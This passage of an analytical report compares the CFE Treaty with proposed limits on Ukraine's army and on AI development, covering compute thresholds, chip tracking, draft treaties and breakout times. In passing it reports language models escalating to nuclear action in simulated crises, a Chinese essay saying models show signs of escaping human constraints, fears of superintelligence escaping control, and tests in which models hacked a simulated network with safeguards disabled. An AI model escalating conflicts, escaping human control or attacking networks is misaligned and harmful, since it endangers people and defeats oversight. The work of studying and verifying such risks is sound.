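The CFE Treaty set national limits without a demilitarised area or a strong outside body, the combination that did worst among great powers. The London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German treaty and the INF Treaty had the same combination. Lippert argues that great powers can shift resources to weapons an agreement does not cover, and that fixed limits work badly when alliances change. The CFE Treaty had the second problem when members of the Warsaw Pact joined NATO. Its Joint Consultative Group could discuss problems but had no authority to resolve them.

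There are only four cases, and two of them were partial successes. Their average success score is 0.25, so the link with failure is strong but not complete. Across the whole set, eight agreements combined national limits with a great-power rivalry, and two succeeded fully. These were the settlements after the Second World War and the 1990 settlement for Germany. Both mainly limited defeated countries or Germany, so they are weak evidence that rival great powers can successfully limit each other.

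The results for ceasefires are harder to interpret because the agreements for Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk had identical scores on all four conditions, but the first two succeeded and Minsk failed. Lippert suggests that Russia was largely satisfied with the situation in Georgia, where it controlled the territory it wanted, and cared more about Ukraine. The Georgian agreement therefore gets the top score for keeping the peace even though it left Russian forces in the breakaway regions, so a high score does not mean that an agreement removed anyone's ability to attack.

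The thesis is more hopeful about arms control in general. Lippert considers about half of 37 agreements since 1918 successful. Twelve are still in force, and Russia belongs to at least seven of them. Success was strongly associated with involving a third country, but only slightly with giving authority to an outside body.

### Limits proposed for Ukraine

Within weeks of the invasion, Russia and Ukraine each proposed limits on the Ukrainian army that used the CFE Treaty's categories. The proposals appear in a draft peace agreement of 15 April 2022, which grew out of talks in Istanbul. The table compares their figures, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *Permanent neutrality for Ukraine, but EU membership allowed* (2024) and the April draft, with Ukraine's pre-war forces.

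| | Before the war | Russia's demand | Ukraine's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active soldiers | 196,600 | 85,000 | 250,000 |
| Tanks | 858 | 342 | 800 |
| Armoured vehicles | 2,381 | 1,029 | 2,400 |
| Artillery pieces | 1,818 | 519 | 1,900 |
| Rocket launchers | 354 | 96 | 600 |

Ukraine offered to keep its ground forces at roughly their pre-war size, with slightly fewer tanks and more rocket launchers. Russia wanted Ukraine to cut its tanks by 60 per cent and its artillery by more than 70 per cent. Russia also wanted to limit the range of Ukraine's rockets to 40 kilometres, while Ukraine wanted a limit of 280. With the shorter range, Ukraine could have hit troops near the front but not the depots and headquarters farther back.

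The Istanbul draft capped weapons, as the CFE Treaty had in 1990, but for a different purpose. The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for both alliances and did not limit air defences. The Istanbul draft limited only Ukraine, and Russia also wanted to cut Ukraine's surface-to-air missile systems from more than 322 to under 190. These weapons protect a country from air attack and are of little use for invading a neighbour. The fact sheet on the draft concludes that Ukraine would have had to promise never to field "a military capable of defending the country".

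Outside guarantees were supposed to make up for this weakness. But according to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, one version of the text required all the guarantor states to agree before any of them helped. Russia was to be a guarantor, so it could have vetoed help against its own attack. The two sides never signed the draft, though in February 2025 an American envoy, Steve Witkoff, called it a "guidepost" for new talks.

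Simonet's proposal of March 2025 is closer to the CFE Treaty's original purpose. It would support a ceasefire with a "mini-CFE", a local agreement that would move heavy weapons out of certain areas, limit their numbers and let inspectors check compliance. Both sides would also give notice of some military activities, including foreign training and aid. Simonet based it on the 1996 agreement for the former Yugoslavia, which limited the same five kinds of weapon as the CFE Treaty and led to the destruction of 6,580 weapons.

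Lippert counts that agreement as a success, but it had a fairly strong outside body and, unlike Russia's war on Ukraine, involved no rivalry between great powers. The Minsk agreements had already limited heavy weapons near the front in eastern Ukraine, with monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Simonet thinks the OSCE's experience there would help it monitor a new ceasefire. The monitors could report violations, but Russia invaded anyway, largely with forces that the local limits did not cover. A new agreement would face the same problem if it left Russia free to build up its army elsewhere.

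Negotiators discussed wider limits again in November 2026, at American-led talks between Russia and Ukraine in Abu Dhabi. Ravid (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the American envoys asked Russia to draft a new security agreement with Europe, including "symmetrical steps" to show that it would not attack again. Russia instead revived its demands of December 2021. Averre writes that Russia's terms would also require Ukraine to give up land that Russia has not captured and accept restrictions on its ability to resist another attack.

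Ukraine has asked its Western backers for ten years of funding for a force of 800,000, according to *Ukraine Wants Western Funding for 800,000-Strong Military for 10 Years After War* (2026). That is much larger than either side proposed in 2022, and more than nine times the size Russia demanded in Istanbul. For a country that Russia has already invaded, the size of its own army matters more than a promise of restraint, and it would take large, verifiable Russian cuts to change that.

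NV's *U.S. and Europe draft new four-point Ukraine peace plan* (2026) reports that American and European officials were drafting a peace package in October. Its four headings were security guarantees, a ceasefire along the front line, reconstruction and energy, with none for limits on weapons. Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026) reports that European diplomats have since said they are ready to discuss limits on where certain missiles may be deployed. They would also consider reviving the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military forces. Missile limits would fill one of the largest gaps in the 1990 treaty, and observation flights could restore some of the information governments lost when Russia ended inspections in 2007.

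## Which parts of an AI programme could be limited? Proposals from 2022 to 2026

The negotiators in Vienna chose five kinds of weapon to limit based on the attack they wanted to prevent. Anyone who wants to limit AI in a similar way first has to decide what an attack with AI would be and which parts of an AI programme it would need.

AI models run on specialised chips, many of them from the American company Nvidia, that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once. To *train* a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips for months. *Inference* means running a trained model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training it. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).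 Nvidia's H100 chip, a common unit of comparison, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that speed, so 10,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What would count as an attack?

In a cyberattack run by AI, a model finds flaws in another country's software and uses them to break into banks, power grids or military networks. The attacker needs a model that can do this and enough chips to run many copies of it. The attacker does not need to train a new model if it can buy, download or steal one.

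Armed forces could also use AI in a strike to choose targets, steer drones or advise commanders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to link all the armed services in one command system, where AI would interpret incoming information and speed up decisions. The Pentagon's plans for the system include nuclear command and control.

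Such systems could lead to an attack that nobody planned. Fujimoto and Benz cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally selected violent or even nuclear action. Limits on chips or training would do little to prevent this, because an army can install an existing model in its command posts. Governments would have to limit the weapons themselves or agree on which decisions AI may make.

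The last possibility is a race to AI strong enough to overpower rivals. A country with a system far more capable than any human expert might disable other countries' weapons before they could respond. Most of the preparation would take place inside data centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a strategy by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) in which countries deter such attempts by threatening sabotage. If those threats are credible, a country close to success has a reason to hurry, and its rivals have a reason to strike first. Common security was meant to prevent crises of this kind.

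Hatz also reports that in a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022), races between closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous. The CFE Treaty deliberately made the two alliances equal, so this is a reason not to simply copy its ceilings. But the finding applies mainly to races without limits. If both sides had to stop at the same level, and each could see that the other had stopped, neither would gain much by hurrying.

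### Five candidates

The treaty's choice of weapons suggested five tests for a component of an AI programme: whether an attack needs it, whether defence needs it less, whether inspectors can count it, whether it is hard to disguise and whether it is slow to replace.

The most capable models have generally come from very large training runs, so a country trying to overpower its rivals would probably need such a run. A country trying only to defend itself may have less need for one. Blackwill and Thomson argued in 1987 that NATO needed tanks largely because the Pact had so many, and a country likewise has less need for the strongest possible AI if its rivals cannot build it either. But limiting these runs could also deprive doctors and engineers of useful models, whereas scrapping tanks did not harm the civilian economy.

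A training run is also an activity, and it leaves behind only the model. Inspectors would have to know what the chips had been doing and for how long. A developer could split one run into several stages and declare each separately. A limit on new runs would not affect existing models, and a country that kept its chips could begin a forbidden run at short notice.

Large clusters of chips are the closest equivalent to tanks. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular sites, but it had looked only for large sites.

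Satellites can reliably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to hide it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container.

Chips are slow to replace as well. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need. The CFE Treaty did not limit tank production, but inspectors enforcing AI limits could track new chips from the factory. Clusters are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because the same one can be used for a cyberattack one day and to protect a hospital by finding flaws in its software the next.

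Automated AI research means using AI to design and test better AI. Researchers call this *recursive self-improvement* when each new system helps to build the next. Automated research may be the fastest route to a decisive lead, and a country doesn't need it to repel an attack already under way. It therefore fits the description of an attack-enabling component better than the other candidates do. The case is still not strong, because a government that feared falling behind would call its own automated research defensive.

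The use of AI to automate AI research is much harder to measure. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. The estimate covered well-specified tasks, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. An outside evaluator can thus estimate the effect of automation, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish AI that does research from AI that helps an engineer write ordinary code. A company that had stopped automated research could also resume it by giving its models new instructions.

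A cyberattack run by AI needs a model skilled at hacking, but defenders need such a model too. A test can show that a model has this skill, but counting such models is pointless because each is a set of computer files that its owner can quickly copy.

The fifth candidate is the large team of deployed agents. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by itself with software tools, and a developer can run thousands of them together. An attacker could use them to probe many networks at once, and a defender to check its own. Counting agents would be like counting sorties instead of aircraft, because their owner can start and stop them at will. But the available chips cap how many can run, so a limit on clusters would also loosely limit teams of agents.

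The ratings in this table are judgements, and better monitoring could change some of them.

| Component | Needed for attack? | Less needed for defence? | Countable? | Hard to disguise? | Slow to replace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training runs | Yes, for a race | Partly | Only with access to the chips | Partly | No |
| Large chip clusters | Yes, for a race or a very large cyberattack | No | Yes, above about 10,000 H100s | Mostly, above that size | Yes |
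| Automated AI research | Probably, for a race | Partly | No | No | No |
| Models skilled at hacking | Yes, for a cyberattack | No | No | No | No |
| Large teams of agents | Often, for a race or a cyberattack | No | Only through the chips | No | No |

None of these five parts of an AI programme has both of the properties that the CFE negotiators found in the mobile bridge, which attackers needed more than defenders and which inspectors could count. Large clusters pass the practical tests but fail the one most closely tied to the treaty's purpose. Automated research comes closer to that purpose, but it doesn't pass the practical tests.

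### Hacking: capability or mission?

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. Without human help, they succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But the network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

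A similar skill can make networks safer. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

The negotiators in Vienna faced the same choice with combat aircraft, which NATO wanted to define by capability and the Soviet Union by mission. A capability limit on hacking models would cover the Glasswing model as well as attackers' models. Defenders who obeyed it would lose a way to find flaws in their own systems, and anyone who broke the limit could exploit the flaws they missed. A mission limit would exempt models that their owners used for defence, but it would be very easy to evade, because a user can change a model's mission by typing a different request, which is far quicker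 than converting an interceptor.

As a compromise, the treaty counted nearly all combat aircraft, whatever their mission, and set a fairly high ceiling. This made sense because an air force needs many aircraft for a large offensive. A ceiling of 50 hacking models would achieve nothing, because a country could copy one model thousands of times.

A finer distinction may be possible between finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A rule could restrict exploit writing, the skill that attackers need more, much as the treaty set a tighter limit on armoured vehicles with cannon than on plain troop carriers. But defenders also write exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, and finding flaws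 takes much the same understanding of software as exploiting them.

Project Glasswing restricted who could use the model without limiting its capability. This gave defenders time to repair their software before others had comparable models. Anthropic could do this because it chose the users and could cut them off. A foreign government could not easily check whether the American military was also using the model to plan attacks. For cyberattacks, rules on access and timing still look more promising than a ceiling on capability, but they require a kind of trust that the CFE Treaty's counting rules were designed to make unnecessary.

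### What the proposed agreements count

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Those rules are meant to slow China down and do not limit American companies' own chips. The proposed international agreements would bind every member.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of these proposals. Four concentrate on verification and leave the limits open. The other four give numbers:

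- Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*
- Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*
- Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*
- Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*

The table shows the levels above which each would ban an activity, or allow it only with a licence or monitoring.

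| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban: training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ban: further training of an existing model | none | 10²³ FLOP | none | none |
| Ban: computing speed | none | none | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Licence or monitoring: training compute | none | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
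| Licence or monitoring: computing speed | none | 16 H100s | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The training bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, even though all four proposals come from people who want strict limits on AI. On 10,000 H100s, a developer would reach the threshold set by Scher and colleagues in about three days and Aguirre's in about eight years. NATO and the Warsaw Pact were adversaries, yet they had named the same ceiling for tanks within three months of opening their talks.

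The proposals differ so widely partly because nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. That amount also falls as developers find more efficient methods. The CFE Treaty could keep the same tank ceiling for decades, but an AI agreement would have to lower its threshold repeatedly to keep covering the same capabilities. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that with each reduction, more people can break the rules using smaller sites that are easier to hide. They expect tracking new chips and watching known ones to remain feasible for longer than finding secret clusters.

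The ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues begins at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100 chips at full speed, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. Their licensing rule begins at about 100 chips, or one container, and monitoring under the plan by Scher and colleagues begins at 16. Enforcing the two lower limits would depend on knowing where every chip went after it left the factory.

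Scher and colleagues set a lower cap on further training because a developer could otherwise start with a legal model and improve it in a series of legal steps. The CFE Treaty's separate limit on lighter vehicles with large guns closed a similar gap below the threshold for tanks. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a new licence for changes that make a model more capable.

### Banning traits: the Sanders–Casar bill

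Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It has not become law. The bill contains a compute threshold, but it defines its permanent bans by what a system can do.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), Sanders's bill defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms human thinking at most kinds of task or could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

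The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that amount. The pause would therefore stop work on nearly every leading model.

The bill's other ban covers any system with at least one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. The ban extends to possessing such a system or using it only within a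 company. This matters for a race because a country could gain a decisive lead from a model it never released.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies already have. This is a fair reading of the text, since the sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Sanders compared the bill to hitting the brakes, so the sponsors might accept much of the objection, although Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI.

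The wording would cause more trouble in a treaty than in a national law, because American courts could eventually decide what a law means, while rival governments would have to agree among themselves. The CFE Treaty combined a general description of a tank with technical thresholds and a list of existing models. The ban on precursors has only a general description, so it is unclear whether the doubling that METR estimated would count as "greatly" accelerating research.

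*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of Sanders and Casar's plan, extended the definition of superintelligence to systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. NATO had a similar reason for counting interceptors, which ground crews could refit for attack. But the result of a refit is fairly predictable, while developers often don't know how much a modification will improve a model until they try it.

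In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, is planning a Human Control Over AI Act. It would also add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

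These narrower bans target the component that can most plausibly be called offensive, but it is also one of the hardest to check. A government can demand a company's records, protect employees who report violations and prosecute the managers, but it has none of these powers over a rival state's laboratories. An international ban would probably also need a limit on chips, so that any secret research would have to be small or slow.

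The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Tests could give a capability rule the measurable threshold that the list of precursors lacks. For example, a treaty could define a hacking model as one that breaks into a particular kind of simulated network, if the members agreed on the test and let others run it.

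### Is AI too general to limit?

Critics of arms control for AI often argue that the technology is too widely useful to limit in this way. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz found this objection repeatedly in a review of research that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. The objection applies equally to comparisons with tanks. AI chips are more like the fuel and lorries that the CFE Treaty left out, which also had many civilian uses.

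Fujimoto and Benz add that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which experts on both sides can check against an objective standard. No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what a model's internal calculations mean, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. Private companies also lead AI development and can change their models faster than governments usually negotiate.

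Hatz replies that comparing two very different technologies can still be useful, because it may show which policies will not work. That is a good defence of studying arms control, but it doesn't show that anyone could limit AI.

In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that having both civilian and military uses does not by itself prevent a technology from being limited by agreement. Much depends on *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see much more to detect a violation. It also matters how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, because inspecting a more integrated technology may expose more secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors would need to see a great deal and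 their access would put the most secrets at risk.

AI models seem to belong in that most difficult group. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability to *foundation models*, which are general models that developers adapt for many purposes. Military and civilian uses can be hard to tell apart in the inputs, the model's capabilities, the purpose of the finished system and its deployment. Because a general model already has broad skills, an army can cheaply convert a civilian one to military use. Hickey's suggestions include agreed red lines, more sharing of information and limits on particular weapon platforms. Platform limits would be a suitable response to the danger of AI-directed strikes, since inspectors can count missile launchers or large drones whatever software they run.

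New measurements can sometimes distinguish similar things. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, experts developed equipment that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Koopmanschap and Barten list several methods that might do something similar for chips, such as classifying the work a chip is doing or repeating part of a declared training run. These could show that a cluster was training a large model, but not whether its owner meant to use the model for medicine or for war.

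The CFE Treaty did not separate offensive tanks from defensive ones either, and its limits applied to both. Governments can count large clusters in the same way, so the objection that AI cannot be counted is too strong. The objection that limits would hold back useful work is harder to answer. Most members saved money by keeping fewer tanks, while a low ceiling on chips would also hold back medical research and ordinary business. One response is to share the benefits of permitted AI widely, as O'Keefe (2024) suggests in *Chips for Peace*, one of the works Hatz reviews. Another is to set the ceiling so high that only the largest projects reach it, but it would then do little about cyberattacks.

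### Where Washington and Beijing stand

US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. He described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there.

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington that week. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits including a ban on superintelligence, and Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Sanders–Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards an international ban. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

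China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that rapid, self-reinforcing growth in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence of concern within the party, and the planned standards are domestic rules, but neither is an offer to accept a ceiling on chips or training.

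The American lead would complicate any negotiation over such a ceiling. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage as unfair. China would therefore have reason to refuse a freeze at current levels. Equal ceilings below the American level would avoid this problem, but the United States would have to give up the lead that Trump has promised to keep.

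## Ceilings, monitored sites and warning time for AI, 2025 and 2026

The CFE Treaty limited how many tanks each alliance could own, where they could be stationed, how many could be ready for use and how many one country could hold. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty that covers several of the same subjects for AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

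Scher and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligent AI would escape human control and kill everyone, not that one country would use AI to attack another. But the rules they propose would bind the United States and China equally, which would also slow a race for a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

### What the draft would require

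The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. At first they would be the only members of its executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. The main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A developer planning a run of more than 10²² FLOP must report it, show the technical body its code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
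- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared data centre that inspectors can monitor.
- Inspectors track new chips from the factory, and the council may cap how many the world makes each year.
- Governments ban research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research that would undermine the monitoring.

Governments would have 120 days to register their clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Under the implementation plan, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The plan allows two years to find the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day registration deadline.

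The table matches the draft's rules with those of the CFE Treaty.

| Rule in the AI draft | Closest rule in the CFE Treaty | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceilings on each kind of weapon | Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations |
| Larger clusters only in declared data centres | Declared storage sites | The chips keep working and can switch from running models to training them |
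| 14 days' notice, and approval, before moving chips | 42 days' notice before taking weapons out of storage | A finished model can leave as a file while the chips stay where they are |
| Tracking of new chips | None | The CFE Treaty did not limit production |
| Limits on research | None | The CFE Treaty did not limit weapons research |
| None | A maximum share for each country | The draft does not limit how many chips a country owns |

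### Place and readiness

Keeping tanks far from the front gave the other side more warning, but keeping data centres far from a rival does not. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send that much data to another continent in under 15 minutes. The draft gathers chips in declared sites for a different reason, so that inspectors can watch them.

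Scher and colleagues also mention the option of putting important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize them if the owner left the agreement. A state that wanted to break the rules openly would first have to recover its chips or build new ones. This would work more like the CFE Treaty's zones than anything the draft requires, but the owner would have to trust the host country.

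The treaty's storage sites reduced readiness by separating tanks from their crews, but chips in the draft's declared data centres would keep running existing models for ordinary customers. The same chips can train a new model, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Slow cables could therefore keep a cluster from training. Its owner would have to replace them before starting a forbidden run, and cameras or inspectors might notice that work.

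Slow cables may not prevent large-scale training for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed controls, cites research in which such training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Ansari also expects it to become harder to tell training models from running them.

The draft would require the owner of a cluster to switch it off if inspectors could not tell what it was doing, and to let them confirm that it stayed off. Switched-off chips are the closest equivalent to stored tanks, but they are much more expensive to keep, because a company loses the income it bought the chips to earn, whereas an army loses little by storing some of its tanks in peacetime.

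### No limit on national shares

Every country would face the same limit on training, but one country could own most of the world's chips. The CFE Treaty's sufficiency rule was meant to prevent that kind of dominance. A similar cap on each country's share of chips would do little to stop secret training, which might need only a small part of a country's chips. The cap would matter much more if the agreement collapsed and countries began to race openly.

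If all its chips worked together, a country with a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, while a rival with 100,000 would need more than nine months. A limit on each country's share of chips would narrow this gap, but it would also restrict ordinary business and require the country with more chips to give up some of its lead.

The draft relies on threats instead. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop a country from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that declared sites would be easier to disable. That might deter a government from breaking the agreement, but a government that planned to break it would also have a reason to strike its rivals' data centres first. The CFE Treaty was meant to reduce the fear of being attacked first.

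### How long a forbidden run would take

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to gain what an agreement forbids once it starts to break the agreement. For the draft's training limit, it depends mainly on the number of chips.

One H100 would need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 28,900 days, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed assumed earlier (10¹⁵ operations per second, of which training uses 40 per cent). A cluster would need 28,900 days divided by its number of chips.

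Scher and colleagues assume, more cautiously, that the developer uses a less precise number format, which doubles the chip's speed, and achieves 50 per cent of the doubled speed. The last column applies their assumptions to the same clusters.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent use | Time on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days |
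| 690 | 42 days | 17 days |
| 1,600 | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours |

The 16-chip limit makes sense under either set of assumptions. A single small cluster would take years to reach the ceiling, and few individuals own 16 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

For larger hidden clusters, inspectors would have to return before a run could finish. A developer with 690 chips who started just after one visit would finish 42 days later, the same as the CFE Treaty's notice period for stored weapons. Inspectors who came every 42 days would arrive as the run ended, while visits every two weeks would leave them at least four weeks to stop it. With 1,600 chips, visits every two weeks could leave only four days, and on the draft's own assumptions the run would be over by the next visit.

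Occasional visits cannot give useful warning about a cluster of 10,000 chips, so inspectors would have to monitor it continuously. The 90-day register would not give much warning either, because about 320 chips could complete a forbidden run between two updates. It would list where chips should be, which would help inspectors notice missing ones, but it would not show what the chips had done.

A developer might also link many small clusters over the internet. With no loss of speed, 43 clusters of 16 chips would match one cluster of about 690 chips. Training across many sites is less efficient than this, but Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Ansari adds that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the leading models. The draft bans linking small clusters and limits their memory to make linking harder.

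Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would break the agreement, but it would not by itself give a country the means to overpower its rivals. Scher and colleagues set this ceiling below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. If the dangerous level were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach it, compared with three days to reach the ceiling. That margin would give the other side more time to respond, much as distance did in Europe.

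### Better algorithms and existing models

That margin would shrink as developers found more efficient ways to train. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A hundredfold margin would disappear in a little over four years at the slowest of these rates and in about 13 months at the fastest.

Small clusters would also become more dangerous. After five years at the slowest rate, a capability that once required 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 4 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100s could perform in about a week. The draft would allow thresholds to be lowered much faster than the CFE Treaty could be amended. Its technical body could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

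The limits on research are meant to slow this process. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview many of them and track where they work. Barnett points out that interviews would be less useful if AI systems did the research themselves.

Barnett also argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He lists 15 ways this could happen and considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that need much less training compute, and the development, release or independent operation of very dangerous models. A government could, with difficulty, find hidden chips years later, but it could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model.

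Barnett counts a model as dangerous enough to require restraint if it can substantially help build a more dangerous one. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to watch clusters far too small for the draft to cover.

The draft would let owners keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. This assumption now looks out of date, because METR found that AI had sped up the improvement of Anthropic's models. An agreement signed now would probably have to monitor how people ran existing models as well as limit the training of new ones.

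The argument that time is running out to limit AI is weaker for hardware. Barnett considers newly made chips much easier to track than chips already sold, and governments could start recording where chips go before they agree on any ceiling.

### What inspectors could check today

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must both confirm that declared work follows the rules and rule out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent kinds of check. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

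Baker and colleagues think each kind of check could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. In July 2025 the checks that relied on people were closest to ready. A determined state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers made substantial progress. Ansari's April 2026 review similarly found that the controls most needed for a treaty were also the least developed.

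| Check | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Inspectors cannot be everywhere all the time |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough estimates | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Identifying training from power and network use | 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
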